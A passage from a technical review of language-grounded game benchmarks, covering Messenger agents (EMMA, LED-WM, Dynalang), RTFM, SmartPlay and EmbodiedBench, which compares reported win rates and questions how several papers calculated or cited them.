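| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Word-count model (Bayesian attention) | 66% | 41% | 2.7% |

The researchers tell one network which sentence belongs to which figure, so it does not have to learn this. Its performance shows how well an agent can do when it only has to read the roles and steer.

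The word-count model has EMMA's structure, but it links symbols to sentences by counting which words and symbols appear together. Counting can't identify the entities from single-combination games. EMMA's lead of 19 points in stage 1 and 44 points in stage 2 is therefore good evidence that it learned some of the names from rewards.

In the version of the game for people, each entity appears as the first two letters of its name, such as "AI" for the airplane. Human players therefore never had to learn the symbols, so the fair comparison is with the network that has the true mapping. That network scores almost the same as the players in stages 1 and 3 and 11 points lower in stage 2.

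Later papers don't always quote these results correctly. Nguyen and Lee list win rates of 88%, 95% and 22% for EMMA with gradual training. The 95% is the training score in the table above, and the other two appear to be training scores too. A reader who took these for test scores would think EMMA won more than twice as many stage 3 test games as it did.

### What the gap in stage 3 isolates

In stage 2, EMMA was only two points behind the network with the true mapping. Its learned links between symbols and sentences were nearly as good as the correct ones, and most of its losses must have had other causes, such as failing to get past a chasing enemy.

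In stage 3, the gap is 70 points. The two networks differ in how they match sentences to figures, and a name is no longer enough to match them. The added difficulty of steering past more enemies can't explain the gap, since the network with the true mapping faces the same enemies and wins 80% of its games.

EMMA's design explains much of the trouble. The query depends only on an entity's symbol, not its movement, so the two planes in the example have the same query. If that query scores 4 against both sentences about planes and 0 against the other four, the weights are 48% for each plane sentence and just under 1% for each of the rest. Both planes therefore get the same vector, an even mixture of "has the message, flees" and "enemy, chases".

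In theory, the later part of the network could still make up for this. It gets three successive grids, in which one mixed vector moves away from the agent and the other moves closer. It would have to learn to extract the half of the mixture that fits the movement, but the rewards for doing so are rare because an agent that can't yet tell the planes apart usually loses.

EMMA doesn't seem to have got that far. An agent that guessed between the lookalikes would win up to a quarter of its games, or about a fifth if it lost as many to enemies as the network with the true mapping does. EMMA won 10%. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, it won only 19% of its training games in stage 3, so it had not learned the task even in training, whereas txt2π in stage 2 had learned the training games but failed on new ones. EMMA's 10% therefore mostly reflects a failure to learn and is weak evidence of how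 well it generalises.

Later systems have done better but still lose most stage 3 games. Peng and colleagues' network wins 32% of them, and Nguyen and Lee's, which adds each figure's past movement to its query, wins 35%.

### Changing the manual

Hanjie and colleagues also tested EMMA on altered manuals, because the standard test always provides a complete set of plainly worded sentences. The alterations included deleting a sentence, using synonyms absent from training and adding negation, each of which tests a different part of the network.

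Deleting a sentence leaves one entity without a description. In stages 1 and 2, a person can fill the gap by elimination because there is one entity for each role. If the dog is the goal and the mage is the enemy, the plane must have the message. EMMA has no direct way to do this. The weights in its lookup always add up to 1, so the plane gets a mixture of the sentences about the dog and the mage. The network then has a representation of the plane that is partly goal and partly enemy, and has to use the other two entities to decide whether to approach or avoid it.

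New synonyms mainly test the text encoder. If "airliner" never appeared in training, the agent was never rewarded for linking that word to symbol 2. But BERT learned from ordinary text that airliners and planes are similar, so the two words have similar vectors and probably lead to similar keys. This outside knowledge doesn't break the rule that the grid and the manual start out unconnected, because BERT's training did not include symbol 2.

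Negation is harder for a method that picks out important words. "The dog is the enemy" and "the dog is not the enemy" use the same words for the name and the role. If the value depended mostly on the word "enemy", the agent would avoid the dog in both cases. To handle negation, the vectors must reflect the word "not", and in a game with three roles the agent must then combine the sentence with the others to work out whether the dog is the message or the goal.

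### How Messenger differs from RTFM

The nearest relative of Messenger is an earlier grid game with a manual by Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2019), in *RTFM*, short for "Read to Fight Monsters". The agent gets a goal such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest" and a document about monsters, teams and weapons. To win, it has to go through a chain of steps:

1. Find the team named in the goal, and look up which monsters belong to it (goblin, jaguar and lynx).
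2. Check which of these is on the grid, and of what element it is made (a fire goblin).
3. Look up what beats that element (fanatical and shimmering weapons).
4. Find such a weapon on the grid (a fanatical sword), pick it up and attack the goblin.

The game also has a monster from another team and a weapon that works only on that monster. Picking the wrong weapon or the wrong monster loses the game.

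RTFM requires more reasoning than Messenger. Zhong and colleagues compared the simplest versions of both games and found that an agent has to follow six cross-references in RTFM's text and three in Messenger's. Both texts are around 30 words long. But RTFM's sentences come from templates, and its grid labels the monsters with the same words as the document. Hanjie and colleagues also mention a 2018 approach by Narasimhan and colleagues that gave the agent the links between text and figures directly. Hanjie and colleagues' own network with the true mapping has the same advantage.

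The RTFM paper also introduced txt2π, so the model's results on RTFM and Messenger can be compared directly. In the simplest version of RTFM, txt2π won 83% of games with combinations of monsters, teams and weapons not seen in training, compared with 0.3% in stage 2 of Messenger. In the full version of RTFM, with moving monsters and larger teams, it won 55% of such games on a small grid after training on gradually harder versions.

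The missing link between symbols and words may not explain the whole difference, because the games also differ in two other ways. RTFM has more than 2 million combinations of rules, too many to memorise, while Messenger has 44 training games. RTFM's test games are also new combinations of the same general kind as those in training, whereas Messenger's test games reverse roles that an agent could have learned to expect. EMMA learned from the same 44 games and won 85% of the test games despite the reversed roles, so both obstacles can be overcome. But the comparison can't show how txt2π would have done with unexplained symbols and 2 million games to learn from.

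## World models trained on Messenger

EMMA learns which action to take directly from the reward. Researchers have also trained world models, which predict the game's next state and reward, so that an agent can practise on the predictions. In Messenger these predictions have to depend on the manual, so a language-conditioned world model reads it first.

Zhang and colleagues write such a model as

$$M_\theta(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid h_t, \ell),$$

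where $h_t$ is everything that has happened in the game so far and $\ell$ is the manual. The model gives probabilities for the next state $s_{t+1}$, the next reward $r_{t+1}$ and whether the game ends, $d_{t+1}$. They were interested in controlling agents through language. If a person tells a robot that the floor is slippery and the robot updates its world model, it can become more careful in every task it practises with that model.

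### One training step

Zhang and colleagues train their model on recorded games. Suppose the manual of one game says that the dog stands still and has the message, the mage chases the agent and is the enemy, and the queen flees and is the goal. The agent is at (5,5), written as (column, row), the dog at (6,5), the mage at (9,5) and the queen at (2,5). The agent moves right. In the recording it gets the message and a reward of 0.5, the mage moves to (8,5), the queen moves to (1,5), and the game continues. Training on this move works as follows:

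1. As in EMMA, BERT and an attention step find the sentence about each figure. The network adds the sentence's content to the figure's own vector, so the dog's vector now also carries "still" and "message".
2. The software writes the move as a row of tokens: the action, then the identity, row and column of each entity, then the reward and whether the game has ended. With $C$ entities this takes $3C+3$ tokens, or 15 if the agent counts as an entity alongside the three figures.
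3. The network predicts each token from the ones before it. If it gave the recorded token a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\ln p$.
4. The update changes the network's parameters to make the recorded tokens more probable.

The probabilities in this example are invented. They compare a network that has matched the sentences correctly with one that ignores the manual and has mostly seen the dog as an enemy:

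| Token | Recorded value | Reads the manual | Loss | Ignores the manual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage's column | 8 | 80% | 0.22 | 30% | 1.20 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 90% | 0.11 | 5% | 3.00 |

The training data doesn't label which sentence describes which figure, so the network can reduce the loss only by learning to match them. It also has more to learn from than EMMA does, because every recorded move shows where each figure went, whereas a stage 2 game gives an agent at most two nonzero rewards.

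An agent can then practise in the world model instead of the real game. It starts with an initial state and a manual, chooses an action, receives the predicted next state and reward, and repeats this until the model predicts that the game has ended.

### EnDi and Dynalang

*Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) still trains directly on reward, without a world model, but puts two agents on the grid with two messages, two goals and an enemy. Its agent, EnDi, divides the figures into those it will deal with and those it leaves to its partner, and chooses its moves based only on the first group. It also learns to predict the partner's moves from the second group, which discourages both agents from going for the same message. Without that prediction, EnDi's win rate on the stage 2 training games fell from 81% to 52%.

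EnDi won 79%, 52% and 11% of unseen games in stages 1, 2 and 3 of the two-agent version of Messenger. The stage 3 figure is not comparable with results from stage 3 of the original game, because the two-agent version has no lookalikes that the agents must tell apart by movement. Its stage 3 adds the requirement to fetch the messages before going to the goals.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, trained a world model called Dynalang on the single-agent game. Dynalang processes the manual one token at a time before play starts, compresses text and observations into a short code, and learns to predict the next code. Its policy trains on imagined 15-step sequences. Dynalang learned the training games faster than EMMA and made some progress on stage 3, where the other agents compared made almost none. Training on stage 3 took 24 GPU-days.

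Lin and colleagues reported results for training games only. Nguyen and Lee later retrained Dynalang from its published code and ran it on the test games, where it won about 3% in stage 1, 4% in stage 2 and 3% in stage 3. (They print 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03 next to percentages for other agents, but these are almost certainly fractions, since an average over five runs of 1,000 games cannot come to 0.03%.) An agent that moves at random wins 7.8% of games in stage 1. Lin and colleagues started each stage from the network trained on the one before, and Nguyen and Lee did not, but that difference can't explain the failure in stage 1, which has no earlier stage. Nguyen and Lee suspect that Dynalang fails because nothing in its design links each sentence to a figure.

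### MESSENGER-WM

Zhang and colleagues built MESSENGER-WM to test whether a world model can predict games that differ from those in its training. It uses the rules of Messenger's stage 2. The training set has 1,536 games with 66 recordings of each, or about 101,000 recordings. In each recording, one of five simple scripts controls the agent. The scripts respectively move at random, avoid the enemy and the goal, walk into the enemy, fetch the message, and try to win, so the recordings include both defeats and victories.

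There are three sets of test games:

| Split | Test games | The three figures | Each figure's role and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewCombo | 896 | never together in a training game | the same as in training |
| NewAttr | 204 | together in a training game | at least one of them new |
| NewAll | 856 | never together in a training game | at least one of them new |

The mage, for example, never stands still in training. A model that has learned that mages always move will mispredict a motionless mage in a test game unless it uses the manual.

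NewCombo is a weak test of reading, because a model can succeed by remembering how each figure usually behaves. Zhang and colleagues trained policies inside a world model that does not use the manual, and these policies still averaged 0.75 out of a possible 1.5 on NewCombo, compared with −0.41 on NewAttr and −0.21 on NewAll.

This table gives the results on NewAll for five world models. The distance error is the average difference between the predicted and true distance from the agent to a figure. Reward precision is the share of predicted rewards other than 0 that were correct. The last column gives the average score, in the real game, of policies that practised inside the model:

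| World model | Distance error | Reward precision | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the manual | 3.00 | 15% | −0.21 |
| ChatGPT (May 2023) matches sentences to figures | 2.89 | 25% | −0.06 |
| Standard Transformer | 1.68 | 50% | 0.30 |
| EMMA-LWM, with EMMA's attention | 1.29 | 70% | 0.62 |
| Gets the correct name, role and movement | 0.92 | 77% | 0.91 |

The standard Transformer can look at any word in the manual at any time and has no built-in step that matches each figure to one sentence. Some of its five training runs did as well as EMMA-LWM, the model from the training step above. Others did as badly as the model that ignores the manual, whereas EMMA's attention made good results reliable.

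EMMA-LWM, which reads the game's manual, made better predictions after seeing one step of a game than the model without the manual did after seeing a third of it.

### Practice with an expert

The policies in the last column learned from an expert rather than by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues trained a new policy for each test game inside the world model, with that game's manual and without playing the real game. In each imagined state, the expert told the policy the best action. The expert was a script that heads for the message and then the goal without trying to avoid the enemy.

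In a second method, the policy copied whole games played by an expert, an EMMA agent trained on the test game itself. The policy never played that game, but the method relies on an agent that has already learned to win it. On NewAttr, policies scored 0.75 with a well-trained expert and 0.29 with a half-trained one.

### LED-WM

Nguyen and Lee (November 2025) aimed to avoid relying on an expert. Their world model, LED-WM, is based on DreamerV3, the general-purpose method behind Dynalang, but has a new first stage that matches sentences to figures.

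Like EMMA, it uses a query to look up the sentence that fits each figure. EMMA's query cannot tell two identical planes apart, so LED-WM adds a record of how the figure has moved. For figure $i$ at step $t$, the record holds

$$D_i^t = \frac{p_i^t - p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t - p_a^t \rVert} \cdot \frac{p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t - p_i^{t-1} \rVert},$$

where $p_i^t$ is the figure's position and $p_a^t$ the agent's. The first factor points from the agent to the figure, and the second points the way the figure has just moved. The product is 1 if the figure moves straight away from the agent, −1 if it moves straight towards it, and 0 if it moves sideways.

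In the stage 3 example from the previous section, the agent is at (5,5). The plane that moves from (5,2) to (5,1) gets 1, and the plane that moves from (8,5) to (7,5) gets −1. Their queries now differ, so the first can match "the plane is fleeing and has the classified report" and the second can match "the airplane is chasing you". The formula is undefined for a figure that stands still, so the software must use some other value.

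Training alternates between playing and practising. The agent plays training games and stores them, the world model learns from the stored games, and the policy practises in the world model's predictions. Nguyen and Lee made two notable changes to DreamerV3:

- LED-WM does not reconstruct the grid. It predicts its own compressed code for the next state, the reward and whether the game continues. Nguyen and Lee found that reconstruction made the policy worse on new games.
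- Rare outcomes count for more. The model's prediction loss for a game is multiplied by $\sqrt{N/n}$, where $N$ is the number of stored games and $n$ the number with the same total reward. If 1% of the stored games are wins, each win counts ten times. Later, when most games are wins, the defeats count for more.

At test time the policy reads the manual and acts without searching through possible futures. Reader, an earlier world model for RTFM that Nguyen and Lee discuss, runs such a search, which may make it too slow for tasks that need quick responses.

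### The scores

These are the win rates that Nguyen and Lee list, with one row added. S2-dev is a version of stage 2 whose test games have the same mixture of movements as the training games.

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | S2-dev | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynalang, retrained | 3% | 4% | | 3% |
| EMMA, listed as without a curriculum | 85% | 45% | | 10% |
| EMMA, listed as with a curriculum | 88% | 95% | | 22% |
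| EMMA with a curriculum, test games (added) | 85% | 85% | | 10% |
| Peng and colleagues' network | 88% | 76% | | 32% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 51.6% | 96.6% | 35.0% |

The third row appears to hold training scores, as noted in the previous section, so the added row, from Hanjie and colleagues, is the one to compare. The second row is also doubtful because its figures for stages 1 and 3 exactly match Hanjie and colleagues' test scores, including the spread between runs. The 10% in stage 3 therefore probably comes from an agent that did have a curriculum.

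LED-WM learned stage 1 in 1 million steps, compared with 30 million for Peng and colleagues' network, but it is clearly worse than that network on stage 2. Nguyen and Lee suggest this is because LED-WM lacks protection against habits such as assuming the dog is always the goal. That can't be the main reason, because S2-dev also gives figures new roles and LED-WM won 96.6% of those games.

The difference between the two tests is the mixture of movements. In the stage 2 training games, every figure moves in its own way, so movement alone is enough to find the right sentence. LED-WM may have learned to rely on this and neglect the names. In a test game with two chasers, that habit would match both of them to the same two sentences. Nguyen and Lee did not test this explanation, but the results on MESSENGER-WM are consistent with it. Its training games include several mixtures of movements, and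 LED-WM did well there:

| Agent | NewCombo | NewAttr | NewAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA-LWM, expert corrects each step | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| EMMA-LWM, copies a strong expert | 1.18 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.20 | 0.44 ± 0.18 |
| EMMA-LWM, copies a weaker expert | 0.98 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.25 | 0.13 ± 0.19 |
| LED-WM | 1.31 ± 0.05 | 1.15 ± 0.08 | 1.16 ± 0.02 |

These are average scores, not win rates. If every game ended in a win or a loss, a score of 1.16 would mean winning 83% to 86% of games.

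Reading the manuals better cannot account for all of LED-WM's lead. Even the world model that is given the correct name, role and movement of each figure produced policies that scored only 0.91 on NewAll. LED-WM's policy probably also learned to play better, because it practised by trial and error instead of copying an expert that ignores the enemy. The experiments also differ in size, as Zhang and colleagues tested 30 games per split while Nguyen and Lee tested 1,000.

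### Stage 3 is still unsolved

In stage 3, where an agent has to match movements to words, LED-WM had the best test score in Nguyen and Lee's November 2025 comparison, winning 35% of games. An agent could win a quarter of games by guessing between the lookalikes, but the network with the true mapping won 80% and expert human players won 84%. Peng and colleagues' network won only 43% of its stage 3 training games, so a large part of the difficulty is learning the task at all.

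LED-WM's average score in stage 3 was −0.11. Its wins contribute $0.35 \times 1.5 \approx 0.53$, so the other 65% of games must average about −0.98. An agent scores −1 if it loses before it has the message and −0.5 if it loses afterwards, so nearly all the defeats seem to come before it has the message. The uncertainty in the average score and win rate leaves room for perhaps a third to come later. One possible reason for the early defeats is that the agent has to choose between the lookalikes after seeing only a few of their moves.

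Nguyen and Lee also tried training the policy further for individual test games. Given a test game's manual and first observation, LED-WM simulated 60 games. If the policy's average score in them was too low, the policy trained on more simulated games. This raised the stage 3 score from −0.11 to −0.01, with a spread of 0.12 between runs, so the gain may be due to chance. On S2-dev, it raised the score from 1.448 to 1.451.

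### What the successes depend on

EMMA, EnDi and Dynalang learned the harder stages by starting from easier ones. EMMA-LWM's policies needed an expert, and Reader needs to search ahead at test time. LED-WM needs none of these, but it relies on information that the software provides. Computing $D_i^t$ requires knowing every figure's exact position and tracking each figure from one step to the next, even when two planes are identical. If the agent saw the game only as pixels, it would have to work out both for itself, and Zhang and colleagues describe separating the figures in such images as an open problem.

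## Messenger in SmartPlay

The Messenger agents described so far had to learn the game first, by playing it or from recordings. *SmartPlay*, a 2023 benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, used the game to test language models that had never trained on it. The benchmark's other five games are a two-armed bandit (a choice between two slot machines with hidden odds), Rock Paper Scissors, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Crafter, and a Minecraft task in which the player must find a certain type of landscape.

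### Nine capabilities

SmartPlay is designed to show which abilities a model lacks as well as how well it plays. It lists nine capabilities that an agent needs and rates how much each game demands of each one. The scales run from 1 to 3 or 4, and on most of them a 1 means that the game hardly needs the capability.

| Capability | Bandits | Rock Paper Scissors | Hanoi | Messenger | Crafter | Minecraft |
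|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text understanding (1–4) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Reasoning (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Following instructions and rules (1–3) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Generalisation (1–3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding the odds (1–3) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from interactions (1–4) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
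| Handling mistakes (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning (1–3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The Messenger column covers levels 2 and 3 (*SmartPlay*'s term for the game's stages). Messenger gets a 3 for text because its sentences vary in wording. The Hanoi instructions are about as long but get a 2, so length has little effect on the score. Messenger's 2 for reasoning means chains of two or three deductions, and its 2 for spatial reasoning means the world is two-dimensional.

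SmartPlay rates Messenger 1 for learning from interactions, meaning that no learning is required. This is surprising because Hanjie and colleagues built Messenger to test whether an agent can learn what its symbols mean by interacting with them.

### What the model reads

The example prompt in the paper's appendix explains the rating. Its manual describes a stationary plane as the enemy, an approaching robot as a "restricted document" and a whale as the main objective. The observation then lists an airplane 7 steps to the south, a fish 13 steps to the south-east and a robot 5 steps to the south-east.

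The grid therefore names its figures in words, so the model does not have to learn which symbol stands for which word. "Robot" appears in both the grid and the manual, and "plane" and "airplane" are nearly the same. Matching "whale" to "fish" takes a little thought, but they are the only pair left.

A language model that has never trained on the game also lacks the habits, such as going to the dog, that misled earlier networks in the test games.

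*SmartPlay* also added a statement of the objective and a piece of "advice" to the manual. Earlier networks had to work out the objective from rewards. The paper summarises the advice as finding the goal objects first and then approaching them, but the printed version suggests that the model list the objects it sees, match each one with a description and decide whether touching it is good or bad. It also warns that names may not match exactly and recommends trying synonyms. EMMA's attention step does much the same matching, but EMMA had to learn it.

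The text gives positions less exactly than BabyAI-Text, which lists steps forward and steps sideways separately. Its distances must count moves along rows and columns, because 13 steps is longer than the longest straight line on a 10 by 10 grid, $9\sqrt{2} \approx 12.7$. "5 steps to your south-east" therefore fits four cells. At a distance of $d$ steps, a diagonal description fits up to $d-1$ cells. The uncertainty shrinks as a figure approaches and is gone at two steps, so it should do little harm when the agent has to dodge an enemy.

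The prompt includes only two steps of history. This limits the agent less than in BabyAI, since the agent sees the whole grid and is told in the text whether it has the message. Two observations are also enough to detect movement. Suppose the robot is 5 steps to the south-east and the agent moves one cell south. The next distance is 4 if the robot stands still, 3 if it moves one cell closer, and 5 if it moves one cell away.

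A short history can still fail to show that an agent is going back and forth. In Minecraft, where the history was also two steps, the models often made several moves north and then several moves back south.

At each step, the software asks the model to think step by step about its next action and then to choose one of the five moves. Each model played 100 games per level. The step limit ranges from 4 in level 1 to 128 in level 3.

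### The scores of 2023

*SmartPlay* reports scores relative to people. If $r$ is a model's average reward, its score is

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{human}} - r_{\min}},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the worst possible result. (The paper prints the numerator as the human score minus the model's, which would give the worst player the highest score, but its results fit the version above.) For Messenger, $r_{\min}$ is −1 and $r_{\text{human}}$ is 1 on both levels. All the models in this table are long out of date:

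| Player | Level 1, relative to humans | Level 2, relative to humans | Level 2, average reward | Level 2, estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 68–74% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 72–77% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.07 | 22–37% |
| Bard | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.21 | 15–32% |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 35–48% |
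| Llama-13B | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.885 | 0–5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.745 | 0–10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.76 | 0–10% |

The level 1 scores are probably plain win rates. The underlying average rewards are all even numbers of hundredths, such as 0.80 and −0.12, as they must be if each of 100 games earns either 1 or −1. Running out of time therefore seems to have counted as a loss.

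In level 2, a win should be worth 1.5 and a defeat −1 or −0.5, since average rewards such as −0.745 only make sense if the half-points for the message count. The last column gives the range of win rates that fits each average, assuming that running out of time carries a penalty of 1, as in level 1. By this estimate, GPT-4 won about 70 to 75% of its level 2 games, compared with 87 to 90% in level 1, although its relative scores are higher in level 2.

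The discrepancy comes from the human baseline. Three players who knew the game well each played five rounds per level and averaged 1 out of a possible 1.5 in level 2. That average would fit 12 wins and three early defeats in 15 games. Hanjie and colleagues' experts, by comparison, won 98% of games at this stage. The researchers may also have mistaken 1 for the maximum. Measured against 1.5, GPT-4's two versions would score 0.74 and 0.77.

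Even so, GPT-4 did well for a model with no practice. The fairest comparison is with Hanjie and colleagues' network with the true mapping, which won 97% and 87% of its test games in the first two stages. The smallest models did little better than random play. Llama-2-13B won 12% of its level 1 games, compared with 7.8% for an agent that moves at random, and with 100 games, chance could explain that gap.

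### Level 3 and the models since

The results do not include level 3, although the benchmark offers it. Trained agents such as EMMA had mostly failed at that level. To limit the number of queries, the researchers chose seven settings from the suite, which included only the first two Messenger levels.

A language model would face a different problem there because the names would be in words, but it would still have to tell lookalikes apart by how they move. In the earlier example, one plane starts three cells north of the agent and another starts three cells east. If the agent waits a step, the text would put the first four steps north and the second two steps east. Even a two-step history would include this clue, but *SmartPlay* did not test whether GPT-4 would use it.

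*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the only paper from 2025 or 2026 that tests language models on Messenger, and it covers level 1. There seem to be no published results for vision-language models or for any of the frontier models of 2026. GPT-4's 2023 scores therefore don't show how current models would do, and these models may well be able to solve level 3.

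Wong and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They raised the limit from 4 steps to 10, because 4 were often too few to reach the goal, and played 20 games per run instead of 100. DeepSeek-R1-14B, which had been trained to reason at length, had the highest median score over three runs, at 0.40. Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.10, Llama 3 8B had −0.15 and Mistral-Nemo 12B had −0.20.

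They also tried three additions to the prompt:

- With "reflection", the model comments on its play after each move.
- With the "oracle", it revises a list of rules of thumb between games.
- With the "planner", it imagines up to three moves ahead.

Mistral-Nemo played a further set of games with and without synonyms in the manual:

| Method | Wins | Collisions with enemies | Wins without synonyms |
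|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Reflection | 2.0% | 37.0% | 4.0% |
| Reflection and oracle | 5.1% | 25.6% | 4.9% |
| Reflection and planner | 7.8% | 34.4% | 9.5% |
| Random moves | 5.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |

Mistral-Nemo hardly did better than random moves, and it hit enemies more often. Removing the synonyms barely helped, so vocabulary was not its main problem. Synonyms were not a great obstacle for EMMA either. It still won 75% of its stage 2 test games when the manual used words it had not seen in training.

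Wong and colleagues blame poor spatial awareness. In one game, Mistral-Nemo first mistook an airplane for the goal, then corrected itself and worked out that it should head south-west to the dog with the message. But it moved east and ran into an enemy.

Some of their other conclusions are doubtful. In the main comparison, Mistral-Nemo's median score with reflection and the planner is 1.00, which would mean winning every game, but its win rate in the table above is 7.8%. Most of the scores for the oracle and the planner are whole numbers, so they may come from single games instead of averages over 20. Unfinished games also seem to have counted as 0 this time. Mistral-Nemo's 7% wins and 32% collisions give −0.25, close to its reported score, whereas counting unfinished games as defeats would give −0.86. If unfinished games did count as 0, an agent that stood still would have beaten both Mistral-Nemo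 and Llama 3 8B.

Wong and colleagues also report that more frequent rewards help, but a random agent, which ignores rewards, improved about as much. When they gave the agent 0.5 for each step towards its target and larger bonuses for reaching it, the share of games in which Mistral-Nemo picked up the message rose from 7.0% to 21.5%, while the random agent's share rose from 5.0% to 19.0%. Something else in the set-up must have changed, perhaps when a game ends or what counts as a pickup.

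### Can six games separate nine capabilities?

*SmartPlay* is designed to show why models fail, which an overall average would hide. A model that does well at Bandits and badly at Minecraft, for example, probably understands odds better than space. The researchers argue that they can analyse each capability separately because every game demands a different mixture of them. *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a study of how well models predict the outcome of games, likewise describes the suite as designed to isolate nine capabilities.

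The calculation does not support so strong a claim. The score for capability $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{\sum_g d_{c,g}\, s_g}{\sum_g d_{c,g}},$$

where $s_g$ is the model's relative score on game $g$ and $d_{c,g}$ is the rating from the table at the start of this section. All nine capability scores are therefore weighted averages of the same few game scores. The ratings for reasoning and planning are identical in every game, so every model necessarily gets the same score for both.

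Games that don't need a capability also count towards it, because the lowest rating is 1 and not 0. For the June version of GPT-4, using its level 2 score for Messenger, spatial reasoning comes to

$$\frac{1.00 + 0.91 + 0.83 + 2(0.93) + 2(0.26) + 3(0.61)}{10} \approx 0.70.$$

The first three numbers are for Bandits, Rock Paper Scissors and Hanoi, which involve no spatial reasoning according to the benchmark's ratings. Without them, the score falls to 0.60.

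A low capability score also doesn't identify the weakness behind it. Crafter is rated 4 for learning from interactions and makes up a third of that capability's total weight, and GPT-4 scored 0.26 on the game. The researchers list learning from interactions among GPT-4's weak points, but Crafter also has the top rating for text, reasoning, rules, planning, generalisation and handling mistakes, and a weakness in any of these could have caused the low score. Comparing two games doesn't solve the problem, because even the most similar pair, Bandits and Rock Paper Scissors, differs on three capabilities.

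*lmgame-Bench*, a later suite of six video games, raises this objection to earlier game benchmarks in general, saying that they "entangle multiple skills". Its own games also mix skills, and an earlier version of its abstract says each one tests a "unique blend of capabilities". To separate these skills, it keeps the game the same and switches modules for perception, memory and reasoning on or off. If a model plays much better when a module describes the screen for it, perception was probably part of the problem.

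The same approach suits Messenger. Wong and colleagues changed only the synonyms, so their result is easier to interpret than a capability score. A language model could also play the same games twice, once with names and once with unexplained symbols and a record of past rewards. The difference in win rate would measure how much of its score depends on the names.

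## EmbodiedBench and instructions in simulated 3D rooms

A few sentences can describe a BabyAI room, and adding a picture in BALROG helped some models and hurt others. A furnished 3D room is harder to describe in words, so it might better test whether a model can act on what it sees. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models as agents in four simulated 3D environments. Two involve household tasks, one navigation and one a robot arm. The first version of the paper covered 19 models, and the published version covered 24.

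### Four environments

| Environment | What the model sees | Actions | Example instruction | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED, 300 tasks | the robot's view of a home | 171 to 298 commands, such as "find an apple" | "Put washed lettuce in the refrigerator" | the objects are in the required state and place |
| EB-Habitat, 300 tasks | the robot's view of a home | 70 commands: go to a piece of furniture, pick up, place, open, close | "Move one of the pear items to the indicated sofa" | the same |
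| EB-Navigation, 300 tasks | a first-person view | 8 moves: a 0.25 m step in four directions, a 90° turn left or right, a 30° camera tilt up or down | "navigate to the laptop" | the agent is within a set distance of the target |
| EB-Manipulation, 228 tasks | a table and a robot arm from the front, with a numbered box around each object | seven numbers that give the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open | "Pick up the star and place it into the silver container" | the objects are arranged as the instruction asks |

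In the two household environments, each goal is a list of conditions in a formal planning language, all of which must be true. For example, the lettuce must be clean and in the refrigerator.

The test is not zero-shot, because the prompt includes several worked examples. It also lists the permitted actions and gives text feedback on whether earlier actions succeeded. The model may plan several actions in one reply. On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o averaged 4.4 replies for 16.3 actions, so it received a new image only about every fourth action. The limit is 30 actions for household tasks, 20 for navigation and 15 for manipulation. An episode also ends if the model makes more than ten invalid actions or sends an empty plan to signal that the task is finished.

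Yang and colleagues sorted the tasks into subsets that each stress one skill. The common-sense version of the lettuce task, for example, refers to the refrigerator only as a receptacle that can keep a vegetable fresh. Changing the wording but not the goal comes closer to isolating a skill than *SmartPlay*'s capability scores do. But each household subset has only 50 tasks. On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o completed 64% of the basic tasks and 54% of the common-sense ones, a gap of about one standard error.

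### From ALFRED to EB-ALFRED

The ALFRED benchmark (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) pairs 25,000 English instructions for household tasks with expert demonstrations in simulated 3D homes. *ALFWorld* (2020) turns these tasks into a text game in which the agent reads descriptions of a room and replies with commands. In a sample game printed in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the text lists an armchair and a coffee table, and the task is to put a pillow in the armchair.

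The original ALFRED required much more visual precision than EB-ALFRED does. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), agents had to mark the pixels of the object they wanted to use, and the demonstrations averaged 50 steps. EB-ALFRED comes from a later version for language models, LoTa-Bench, where the agent refers to objects by name.

In EB-ALFRED, the command "find" takes the agent to any object in the scene, whether or not it is in view. *RoboAgent* (2026) contrasts this with ALFWorld, where efficient exploration matters more. EB-ALFRED has more varied tasks than ALFWorld, such as slicing food, and its instructions are longer and often describe an object instead of naming it. EB-Habitat falls between the two in how much exploration it requires, because its agent can go only to furniture and may have to visit several places to find a pear.

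### Slicing and heating a tomato

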